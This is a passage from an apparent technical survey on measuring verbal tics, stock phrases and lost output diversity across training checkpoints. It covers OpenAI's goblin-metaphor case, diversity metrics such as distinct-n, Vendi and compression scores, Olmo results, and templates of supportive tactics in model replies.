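A phrase is a verbal tic only if the situation gives little reason for it, so even a well-established rise in its use may be harmless. Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the share of answers that contain a phrase and the share of answers in which annotators judge at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate.

In the worked example, the phrase could be "I'm so sorry for your loss". At the start, 45 of the 60 answers that contain it reply to bereaved people, and annotators object to the other 15. Later, 60 of the 310 answers that contain it reply to bereaved people, and annotators object to the other 250. Unwarranted uses have risen from 1.5% to 25% of all sampled answers and account for nearly all the growth. If the later 310 answers had all gone to bereaved people, the same rise in frequency might be an improvement.

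Annotators should not know which checkpoint produced an answer, and the team should report how often annotators agree. They may often disagree about validation, because people differ on whether "your feelings are completely valid" is a fitting reply to someone who failed an exam. Wu and colleagues propose this protocol but collected no model answers of their own, so it is still unclear how reliably people can make these judgements.

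An easier check is to compare how often the phrase appears in replies to different kinds of message. If the warehouse worker and the student now receive it as often as the widower, its use no longer depends on what the person wrote.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. It is the best documented trace of a lexical habit through training, though the habit has nothing to do with comfort.

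In November 2025, OpenAI began checking GPT‑5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Since the GPT‑5.1 launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI looked at the words again only when GPT‑5.4 brought a larger increase.

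This time the investigators divided the traffic by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The instructions explain part of the difference, and people who choose this personality may also ask about different things than other users do.

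The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reward scores for training samples that answered the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was in any of them.

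A reward for the Nerdy personality did not explain why goblins also appeared without that personality. The team tracked mentions through training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. This is plausible because both conditions train the same weights, but OpenAI describes no run without the Nerdy reward, which would have ruled out another cause acting on both. Equal proportional increases can also hide very different amounts. For example, a rate that goes from 2% to 6% of answers triples, as does one that goes from 0.02% to 0.06%, but only the first increase would bother many readers.

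The next model can also learn a rewarded habit from its training data, because developers can reuse answers sampled during reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which a count alone would not have shown.

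OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in traffic from GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop reflects the removal of the setting that produced most of them, and the model itself need not have changed. GPT‑5.5, which never had the personality, used such words more than GPT‑5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning the listed creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

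OpenAI removed the training reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Making both changes at once was a sensible way to eliminate mentions of goblins, but it meant that researchers could not tell from a later fall in mentions how much each change had contributed.

The written account also gives percentages for the early rises but not the underlying rates. A 175% increase could be a rise from 2 to 5.5 answers per 100,000, or from 2 to 5.5 per 100. Because these figures come from live traffic, some of the rise may reflect changes in what users were asking.

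A developer could trace "You're not alone in this" through the same steps, but would probably notice it later. Goblins are rarely relevant to an answer, so even a few mentions look strange, while a comforting phrase often suits the user's message.

### What a phrase count misses

If a developer suppresses a phrase, its replacement may become a new stock phrase. When Paech and colleagues' sampler detects a banned phrase in a model's output, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Their pipeline runs at least two rounds, and according to a comment in the configuration file, the extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. A team tracking "I'm so sorry you're going through this" should likewise repeat its search for new phrases at every checkpoint, because it could otherwise mistake a switch to "That sounds incredibly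 hard" for success.

Training a model to use fewer stock phrases can also make its language less varied. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with DPO to avoid about 8,000 overused patterns. The patterns became 81% rarer, but a combined measure of lexical diversity fell to 74% of its original value. Their own training method, which adjusts only the word choices where a banned pattern would begin, reduced the patterns by a similar amount and kept diversity at 95%.

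Summary measures of repetition don't depend on a fixed list of phrases, but they also don't identify which phrase a developer should look for. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that one such score for story writing rose from 11.51 to 13.58 when a small Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning with a rubric-based reward. A recipe with staged training and pairwise comparisons brought the score down to 7.52. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase or reduce repetition, depending on how the developer sets up the reward.

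A phrase list misses paraphrases. Wider search patterns can catch some of them, such as "you are not alone" and "you're far from alone", but no pattern covers every way of offering the same reassurance. For example, in its announcement of GPT‑5.3 Instant, OpenAI praises the new model for answering the question about love in San Francisco without the line "you're not broken, and it's not just you". But the new answer begins by saying that the difficulty is usually not because something is wrong with people, later has a heading "You might not be the problem", and near the end adds "Not a personal failure." A search for the old line would find nothing, although the answer gives the same reassurance three times. Detecting such paraphrases requires labelling what each sentence does for the reader, which is how researchers look for templates of tactics.

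## Measuring diversity from one training checkpoint to the next

A policy can stop producing a stock phrase and still lose variety overall. A diversity measure summarizes a whole set of answers as a single number, which a team can track across checkpoints. Some measures compare words, while others compare grammar or meaning, so two measures can move in opposite directions during the same run.

### Distinct words and phrases

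The simplest measure takes all the n-grams in a set of answers and divides the number of different ones, U, by the total number, T:

distinct-n = U / T

"You are not alone. You are not alone." has eight words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.5. The score tends to fall as answers grow longer, because long texts keep reusing common words. The usual correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides U by the number of different n-grams that T random draws would produce:

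EAD = U / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)]

Here V is the size of the model's vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over sequences of one to five tokens and cap it at 1.

EAD's correction for length can be too weak. Suppose sixteen answers of 200 tokens contain 640 different tokens, and the vocabulary has 100,000. Distinct-1 is 640/3,200, or 0.200, and EAD divides by 3,149 instead, which gives 0.203. If the answers double in length and the number of different tokens rises to 960, distinct-1 falls to 0.150 and EAD to 0.155. The formula assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but real answers reuse words like "you", "that" and "feel" often. If answers grow during training, the team should cut them all to the same length before scoring them.

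Both scores pool the n-grams from all the answers, so repetition within one answer lowers them just as a paragraph shared between two answers does. They also count paraphrases as variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) compares several measures on a benchmark by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant. For one part of the benchmark, people wrote five different continuations of a text and then paraphrased one of them five times. With the best possible cut-off, distinct n-grams separated the varied sets from the paraphrased ones with 68–77% accuracy, depending on the task. A measure of sentence meaning reached 79–90%, and guessing would give 50%.

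### Compression and grammatical templates

A file compressor such as gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy. The compression ratio of a set of answers is the size of the original text divided by its compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. The ratio reflects repeated strings of many lengths, so the team doesn't have to choose an n-gram length.

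In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replace every word with its part-of-speech tag, such as "adjective" or "plural noun", before computing the ratio, so that it reflects repeated grammar instead of repeated words. They gave the model OLMo-7B only a start-of-text marker. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it produced the same text every time, and the ratio was about 703, compared with about 6 when it sampled at random.

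Gzip looks for matches only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, or roughly twenty answers of 300 words. It will therefore detect a sentence that appears in every tenth answer but may miss one that appears in every fiftieth.

Shaib and colleagues also search the tags for templates, which are sequences of four to eight tags that recur often in a sample. In practice, they take the 100 most frequent sequences. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and "I'm so glad you're talking about this" have all the same tags, so one template covers both. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from two million generated stories. "Felt a spark of" occurs in 3.7% of the stories, "felt a rush of" in 3.5% and "felt a sense of" in 2.3%. Counting tags instead of exact phrases combines these three fairly rare phrases into one common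 pattern.

From the templates, Shaib and colleagues calculate two scores:

template rate = answers with at least one template / all answers

templates per token = average number of templates per answer / average number of words per answer

The template rate can easily get so close to 100% that it has almost no room to rise. In OLMo-7B's summaries of film reviews, it was 96–98% under every sampling setting tested. Finke and colleagues compared their stories with an older collection in which 59% of stories contain "Once upon a time". The template rate was 100% in the old collection and 89% in the new one. Templates per token fell from 0.026 to 0.016, a much larger relative drop, even though the new stories are longer. Templates per token is therefore the better score for tracking convergence.

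A team can pool equal numbers of answers from all the checkpoints, list the 100 most frequent sequences in the pool, and apply that list to each checkpoint. Every sample has 100 most frequent sequences, however varied it is, so making a new list at each checkpoint would change what the score measures. Many sequences on the list will be ordinary English grammar, so only the change in the score between checkpoints is informative.

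Grammatical templates seem to come largely from pretraining. Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appear in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. OLMo-7B already predicted templated text more easily than other text at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. Their tasks included summaries of news, films and medical evidence, but no supportive writing. Still, if a supportive model's templates have the same origin, a high template score after reinforcement learning may be mostly due to pretraining.

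### Distances between meanings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The semantic diversity of K answers is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

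An average over pairs can't distinguish a few tight clusters from a loose spread. The Vendi score can. It starts from the K × K matrix of cosines, divides every entry by K, and combines the eigenvalues λ of the result:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and K when they are all unrelated, so it measures the effective number of different answers.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the widower. Two are the same apology, two are the same question about the cups, and the apology and the question have a cosine of 0. The matrix of cosines is:

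| | Apology | Apology | Question | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each 2 × 2 block of ones has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Dividing by 4 gives the whole matrix eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so the sum of λ log λ is 2 · ½ · log ½ = −log 2, and the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2. The mean distance for the same four answers is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, because two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1.

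Other sets of four answers compare as follows:

| Four answers | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Three identical answers and one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| All different, with a cosine of ⅓ for every pair | 0.67 | 3.46 |

The top and bottom rows have the same mean distance, but only the top one consists of two stock replies. The highest possible Vendi score is the number of answers, so a team should compare only sets of equal size. Karouzos and colleagues point out that if both scores use the same embeddings, neither independently confirms the other.

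Embedding distance can rise with rewording alone. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to maths problems used the same approach. An n-gram distance and an embedding distance both sometimes contradicted these judgements. Small changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches. Solutions to the same problem also repeat its conditions and set-up, which made different approaches look more alike. Where this overlap was large, both distances were worse at picking out different approaches.

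Supportive replies can use the same tactic in different words, as in "That sounds so hard" and "What a difficult time." Nearly every reply to the warehouse worker will also mention her lost job, whatever else it says.

Lee and colleagues then examined reinforcement learning methods that reward variety directly. They used a language-model judge, which had agreed with people's labels 85% of the time, to count the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the expected number fell from 1.96 to 1.76 under ordinary GRPO. It fell further, to between 1.51 and 1.57, under three methods that rewarded variety in embeddings, wording or equations, although these methods preserved the kind of variety they rewarded. A team that adds a diversity measure to the reward therefore needs a different measure to check the result.

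### Surprise given the other answers

Khoriaty and colleagues avoid embeddings. They show a base model several answers to one prompt in a row and record how well it predicts each one from those before it. For the k-th answer r_k to a prompt p, the surprise in bits per byte is

a_k = −log₂ θ(r_k | r₁, …, r_(k−1), p) / (length of r_k in bytes)

where θ is the probability that the base model assigns. If the answers share a template, the model picks it up and a_k falls as k increases. If they have little in common, a_k stays about level. Averaging over random orders of the answers removes the effect of which answer happens to come last.

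Random characters would also keep the surprise high, so the final score includes a coherence term, C. With h̄ as the average surprise per byte when the model sees each answer on its own,

C = 2^(−h̄) and score = C × a_n

where n is the number of answers. Suppose each of ten answers has a surprise of 1 bit per byte on its own, so that C is 0.5. If the other nine don't help to predict the tenth, the score is 0.5. If a shared template cuts the last surprise to 0.4, the score is 0.2. For random characters at 6 bits per byte, C is 1/64 and the score is only 0.09.

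The score can also fall without the answers becoming more alike. If each answer becomes more predictable from the prompt alone, at 0.5 bits per byte, and seeing the other answers still doesn't help predict it, the score is 0.71 × 0.5, or 0.35. Plotting the whole curve from a₁ to a_n distinguishes this case from a shared template, because here the curve starts lower but stays flat.

The result also depends on which base model makes the predictions. Khoriaty and colleagues expected coherent answers from several templates to score higher than scrambled ones, but with Qwen2.5-3B the coherent ones scored 0.19 and the scrambled ones 0.29. Their score was also less accurate than sentence embeddings on all nine tasks in Tevet and Berant's benchmark. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the score's form after seeing those results, so even this comparison may overstate its accuracy. The score is still useful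 as a second measure because it doesn't share the embedding model's particular weaknesses.

### A protocol for checkpoints

As with phrase counts, only the policy's weights should differ between two measurements, so the test messages, system prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning mode all stay fixed. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the Olmo 3 base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of its recommended settings, semantic diversity fell by 11% and EAD by 18%. A team that changed sampling settings halfway through a run could mistake the effect for convergence.

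The number of answers must also stay fixed, because most of these scores depend on it. With N prompts and K answers to each, every measure D has two versions:

per-prompt diversity = average over prompts of D(the K answers to that prompt)

across-prompt diversity = average over k of D(the k-th answer to every prompt)

The second version takes one answer from each prompt, scores that set, and repeats this for all K sets. Scoring all N × K answers together would mix the two kinds of diversity. Differences in topic between prompts raise across-prompt scores, but the topics are the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain a fall in the score. The across-prompt distance will drop if replies stop mentioning details such as the two cups and the landlord, which is the loss the team wants to detect.

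Repeating the training run with different random seeds shows whether a fall in diversity is typical. The team should plot each run as a separate curve, because an average could hide that diversity collapsed in only one run out of three.

Plotting diversity against the training step shows when a fall began, but is a poor way to compare runs that learn at different speeds. Suppose one run loses a third of its semantic diversity by step 1,000 and another, with a stronger KL penalty, loses a tenth. The second setup may preserve diversity better, or its policy may simply have moved less from the starting model. Plotting diversity against the KL divergence from that model helps distinguish these explanations. If the two curves coincide, the second run kept more diversity only because its policy had moved less.

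A third plot, of diversity against reward, shows how much diversity each training recipe loses in reaching the same reward. If diversity keeps falling after the reward has levelled off, the optimiser may be narrowing the policy more than is needed to earn that reward. This isn't conclusive, because near the optimum a very small gain in reward can make a stock opening much more common.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, follow much of this design, though they study values, not style. They trained models to favour one side of everyday questions about cultural values, such as individual autonomy versus group interests, and tested checkpoints throughout each run. They used two training methods, and varied the strength of the penalty for diverging from the base model across separate runs of each. They kept some questions out of training, including all those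 about work and family.

Their checkpoints showed that supervised fine-tuning took effect early, with models choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At each checkpoint they also instructed the model to take the opposite side, and it gradually lost the ability to do so. With a weaker penalty, it lost more of this ability in the same number of steps. A support team could adapt the second test by asking each checkpoint to answer the warehouse worker's question first and leave out the reassurance. If the model can still do this, it has acquired a habit that an instruction can override, which is less serious than losing the ability.

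### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks with about 500 prompts each. Seven of the models are the base model and the models from three successive training stages in each of two lines, Think and Instruct. Think models reason in writing before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before scoring the answers.

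The table gives semantic diversity as a share of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss of diversity came at supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct line lost another 23 points at preference optimisation. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Diversity therefore fell from 100% to 38% during Think's fine-tuning, then rose to 62% during Instruct's, so the second round of supervised training restored much of what the first had removed.

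Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think's examples came from two teacher models and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the two lines also differ in starting point and answer format, and no run changed only the sources.

On average, reinforcement learning raised semantic diversity by 4 points in Think and lowered it by 5 in Instruct. The Instruct average depends heavily on one task, school arithmetic, where diversity fell by 37 points. Without that task, the average drop is about 2 points. The reward checked mathematical answers directly, so the average effect can be small even when the effect on the kind of task being rewarded is large. A run that rewards comfort might likewise greatly change the diversity of comforting answers but barely change diversity on a general benchmark.

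The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. They kept all of it in story writing, where a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of their rewards concerned stories, so training put little pressure on their story writing to change. They were also much less accurate than the final Think model, scoring 50–61% on school arithmetic compared with its 93%.

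The authors suggest that Think regained some diversity because its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, which let the policy return to answers that earlier stages had suppressed. They did not test a version with the penalty. Instruct used the same method and lost diversity, so the starting point must matter too.

Lexical diversity often rose while semantic diversity fell. Between the base model and the final Think model, EAD for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models use varied wording for nearly the same content. Part of the rise in EAD is probably due to the settings used for the base model, which scored 0.36 on stories at its recommended settings. Any repetition within the base model's answers would have lowered its score further.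 In the Think line, reinforcement learning by itself had the opposite effect, making wording more uniform on nearly all tasks while semantic diversity rose slightly.

The study also measured whether answers to the same prompt contradict each other. For each pair, a classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies the other and the probability that it contradicts the other. The study subtracts the second probability from the first. The diversity score is 1 minus the average of these differences, so a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. The stories stayed above 1 in every model. On conversations about contested topics, Think finished at 1.04 and Instruct at 0.95, although both had kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. Replies to the warehouse worker could also be similarly worded but contradict each other, with some telling her to speak to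 her landlord now and others telling her to wait.

Another experiment made the Think models skip their written reasoning. The paper reports that this recovered no diversity on any task, but in its own figures the final model's semantic diversity rose on three summarisation tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of mistakes.

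These results may not carry over to supportive language, since none of the 15 tasks was emotional support and the final stage used verifiable rewards, not an empathy grader. The study also measured only per-prompt diversity, and only at the ends of stages, so it doesn't show how diversity changed across prompts or during each stage.

### Lost errors and real narrowing

A fall in diversity can be an improvement. If half of a base model's answers to an arithmetic problem are correct and each of the others contains a different mistake, training that removes the mistakes will make the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect by calculating semantic diversity twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. The difference between the two comes from the variety of errors, so a fall among the correct answers is a loss of diversity that the removal of mistakes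 doesn't explain.

On the school arithmetic problems, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remained after removing the errors. The share of the loss due to real narrowing varied widely between the six tasks with checkable answers. By the paper's calculation, it was 83% on a test of following precise instructions and less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

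Even with an answer key, the comparison uses different prompts for different checkpoints. It needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so a weak early checkpoint is measured mainly on prompts that are easy for it, while a later one is measured on nearly all prompts. Restricting the analysis to prompts that qualify at every checkpoint would remove this difference.

Supportive language has no agreed set of correct answers. A reply that tells the widower to cheer up and throw the cups away is plainly bad, and its disappearance during training does no harm. A reply that asks who used to make the tea might strike one reader as perceptive and another as intrusive. Whether researchers count such replies as errors determines how much of the fall in diversity looks like real narrowing.

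Using the training grader to decide which replies are errors would be circular. If it favours validation followed by advice, it will reject unusual replies, and the analysis will count their disappearance as the removal of errors. Another language-model judge may have the same bias, and so may human raters, since those in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study scored templated answers as more empathic than human ones. Karouzos and colleagues used a judge to compare quality on tasks without an answer key, but they didn't try to separate the removal of errors from other losses of diversity on those tasks.

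A more defensible filter would exclude only replies that clearly fail because they are incoherent, ignore the message, invent facts about the person or could put them in danger. The team would write these criteria before seeing any results, and annotators would apply them without knowing which checkpoint produced each reply. The team could then recalculate diversity with a stricter filter. If diversity falls with both filters, removing bad answers is unlikely to explain the fall.

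### OLMo-2 and the earlier RLHF comparison

Kirk and colleagues had already compared supervised and reinforcement-learned policies in a 2024 ICLR paper. Karouzos and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that diversity fell both per prompt and across prompts. The study still matters here because its reward model was trained on human preferences, so its training was closer than Olmo 3's to a run that rewards comfort. But its main diversity results are for summaries, and Kirk and colleagues didn't release the 16 answers per prompt used to measure diversity, so nobody else could apply newer measures to them.

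Khoriaty and colleagues tried to fill that gap with OLMo-2, an earlier 7-billion-parameter family. They drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 from the base model and from the model at the end of each later training stage. They cut all the answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes and dropped prompts with too little text left. On the 150 general prompts that remained, their diversity score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference optimisation and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. On 39 prompts from a novelty benchmark, it fell from 0.481 to 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303 over the same stages.

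Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the general prompts, and reinforcement learning for less than 3%. This last stage used verifiable rewards, as it did for Olmo 3. The large first drop also includes a change of format, because the trained models received each prompt in a chat template and the base model did not. From the second answer onwards, every trained model's surprise curve lay below the base model's, as one would expect if the trained models' answers shared patterns. Diversity in the same texts also fell when measured with EAD and with an embedding measure.

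The answers were at most 100 tokens long. In a supportive reply, that would cover the apology and the first words of validation, but usually not the list of advice or the closing referral. Khoriaty and colleagues published all 12,000 answers they generated, so a team can test its own diversity measures on them before paying for a training run.

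## Finding templates in the order of supportive moves

Two replies can share hardly any words and still make the same moves in the same order. Phrase counts and part-of-speech templates miss this repetition because a model can restructure every sentence and keep the same sequence of moves. A researcher can find it by labeling each passage with its tactic, writing each reply's tactics as a string of letters, and looking for patterns that many strings share. Gueorguieva and colleagues did this for answers from six released models and two groups of people.

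### The ten tactics

The first set of categories came from a review of psychological research on empathy and social support. Three raters then read answers and revised the categories until they settled on ten. The examples in this table are invented.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | States their own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | Affirms or normalises a feeling | "Anyone would feel that way." |
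| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You still set out two cups." |
| Advice | A | Suggests an action | "Ring your landlord this week." |
| Information | I | Gives facts or resources | "Some universities allow a third attempt." |
| Empowerment | E | Praises strength, worth or ability | "You'll get through this." |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "One exam doesn't decide a career." |
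| Self-disclosure | – | Shares their own experience | "I failed anatomy too." |
| Assistance | – | Offers personal help | "I can read your letter first." |
| Questioning | – | Asks about the person or the situation | "Who used to make the tea?" |

Self-disclosure, assistance and questioning have no letter here because none of the published patterns includes them.

The raters labelled phrases, not whole sentences. "It's understandable that you feel overwhelmed" counts as validation followed by paraphrasing, because it affirms a feeling and then describes it. "You're not alone" is validation unless the writer describes a similar experience. Consecutive passages that use the same tactic count once, so six suggestions in a row become a single A.

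### Reading a pattern

Suppose a model writes to the widower: "I'm so sorry. You still set out two cups every morning, and that makes complete sense. You could ask a neighbour round for breakfast, since company often makes mornings easier. You're stronger than you think." Labelling each phrase with one letter gives the sequence XPVAIE.

The shortest published pattern, Pattern 1, is written in the notation of regular expressions, which programmers use to search text:

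`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret requires the match to begin at the start of the answer. `X?` allows one emotional expression or none. `[PV]+` requires one or more letters, each P or V. `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression, one piece of empowerment or neither, and `[AIP]+` requires one or more letters, each A, I or P. In the widower's reply, X fits the first part, PV the second and AI the last, which leaves only the final E unmatched.

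Coverage within answers is the average share of a matched answer's letters that the pattern accounts for. For this reply, the share is 5/6, or 83%. Coverage across answers is the share of all answers that the pattern matches. Shorter patterns tend to match more answers but account for less of each. Gueorguieva and colleagues combined their own reading of the data with a computer search for patterns that did well on both measures.

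Their longest pattern, Pattern 5, adds four more blocks:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

A short answer can end before Pattern 5 does, so the reported figures for Pattern 5 also include answers that one of the shorter patterns matches in full. The widower's reply counts because Pattern 2 (Pattern 1 followed by `[VXER]+`) matches all six of its letters.

### Two studies of models and people

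Study 1 used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health. Three models answered every post, giving 303 answers. The team also hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields through the freelance site Upwork, who wrote 290 answers. All three raters labelled 100 of these answers, and one rater labelled the rest. Agreement among the three was fairly good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

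Study 2 used 1,000 new posts and newer models from the same three families. The models produced 2,962 answers instead of 3,000 because a content filter blocked GPT-4o on 38 posts. For human answers, the team took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the text using the raters' codebook, since labelling this much by hand was impractical.

| Writer | Pattern 1, across | Pattern 5, across | Pattern 5, within |
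|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Hired writers | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The team found the patterns in Study 1, so Study 2 is a fair test of whether they carry over to new answers. They do, though less well for GPT-4o and Qwen3. It's hard to say why, because the posts, the models and the labeller all changed between the studies.

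Models and people also chose different tactics. In Study 1, each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its answers and validated in at least 90%. No model answer disclosed a personal experience, but 17% of the hired writers' answers and 68% of the Reddit comments did. *HEART* (2026), which sorts support into 15 strategies, also found that people spread their choices more evenly than models did. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71–80 for four model families.

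Labelling errors may have affected the Study 2 figures. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.70 on the hand-labelled answers. It was 0.84 for advice, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. Confusing validation with reappraisal often doesn't affect whether an answer matches a template, because `[VXER]` includes both, but confusing validation with information can prevent a match.

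Zhan and colleagues built a cheaper labeller from a set of 3,164 hand-labelled sentences. They trained it on the answers to 80% of the posts, but tested it only on answers written by people. A team that labels answers from checkpoints should test its labeller on answers from early and late in the run. If the labeller labels stock validation more accurately than unusual validation, its accuracy will rise as the policy converges, and that rise will look like a change in the policy's tactics.

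### How much of the template is order?

Pattern 5 constrains order less than its length suggests. The sets `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` share no letters and together contain all seven, so any sequence of those seven tactics can be cut into alternating blocks from the two sets. An answer that matches Pattern 1 fails to count for Pattern 5 only if it also contains self-disclosure, assistance or questioning.

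The results fit this reading. Qwen2.5 asked questions in 0.9% of its answers and offered assistance in 0.9%, and its coverage falls by one point between the two patterns. Coverage falls by 21 points for the hired writers, who used these tactics more. The 83–90% figure therefore mostly reflects how models open their answers and which tactics they leave out. It doesn't mean that 83–90% of answers follow one eight-step sequence.

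The opening is also fairly loose. P belongs to both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, so the sentence "It's understandable that you feel overwhelmed", labelled VP, matches all of Pattern 1 without offering any advice. For an answer that uses X, P, V and A once each, 15 of the 24 possible orders (63%) match Pattern 1.

A team can measure the contribution of order by shuffling the letters of each answer many times, merging adjacent repeats, and recalculating coverage. If 90% of the real strings match and 55% of the shuffled ones do, 35 points come from order and the rest from the choice of tactics. Gueorguieva and colleagues report no such comparison. Their Study 1 models would probably show an effect of order, because shuffling would often put advice or information first, which rules out a match. It is less certain that the hired writers' 61% on Pattern 1 would show one.

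We can test order more directly by counting transitions, or how often one move immediately follows another. *Argument Collapse* (2026) labelled the function of each paragraph in opinion essays, then counted the transitions between them. In one of its two collections, 29.4% of transitions out of a supporting paragraph led to a proposal in model-written essays, compared with 12.3% in human-written ones. In the other, the figures were 17.7% and 7.2%. For supportive language, the equivalent would be a table of how often advice follows validation at each checkpoint, read alongside how common advice is overall.

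### Would people match a pattern of their own?

The low human figures show that people rarely follow the models' template, but they might follow a different one. Gueorguieva and colleagues do not report a pattern fitted to human answers alone. Many Reddit comments could open with self-disclosure and then move on to advice, and Pattern 1 would not match any of them. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) found that supporters trained in a staged method usually asked questions and explored the problem before offering comfort. They adjusted the stages, but the order was still recognisable.

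A fairer test would run the same search separately on half of the human answers and half of each model's answers, with all ten tactics available, and compare coverage on the remaining halves. The human answers would probably still be more varied, but the difference might be much smaller than 83% versus 6%.

The comparison with Reddit is also uneven, because each model answers a hundred or a thousand posts, while the Reddit comments come from many people. One person who answered a hundred posts might open most of them the same way. The hired writers contributed about eleven answers each on average, so the existing data would allow a rough check of how often individuals repeat themselves.

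The instructions also differed in Study 1. The hired writers were asked to reply as a close friend, at any length, and the models as a peer supporter, in 100–150 words. The word limit might have encouraged compact outlines, but length can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the hired writers', and still matched Pattern 5 about twice as often. The assigned role might also explain some of the difference.

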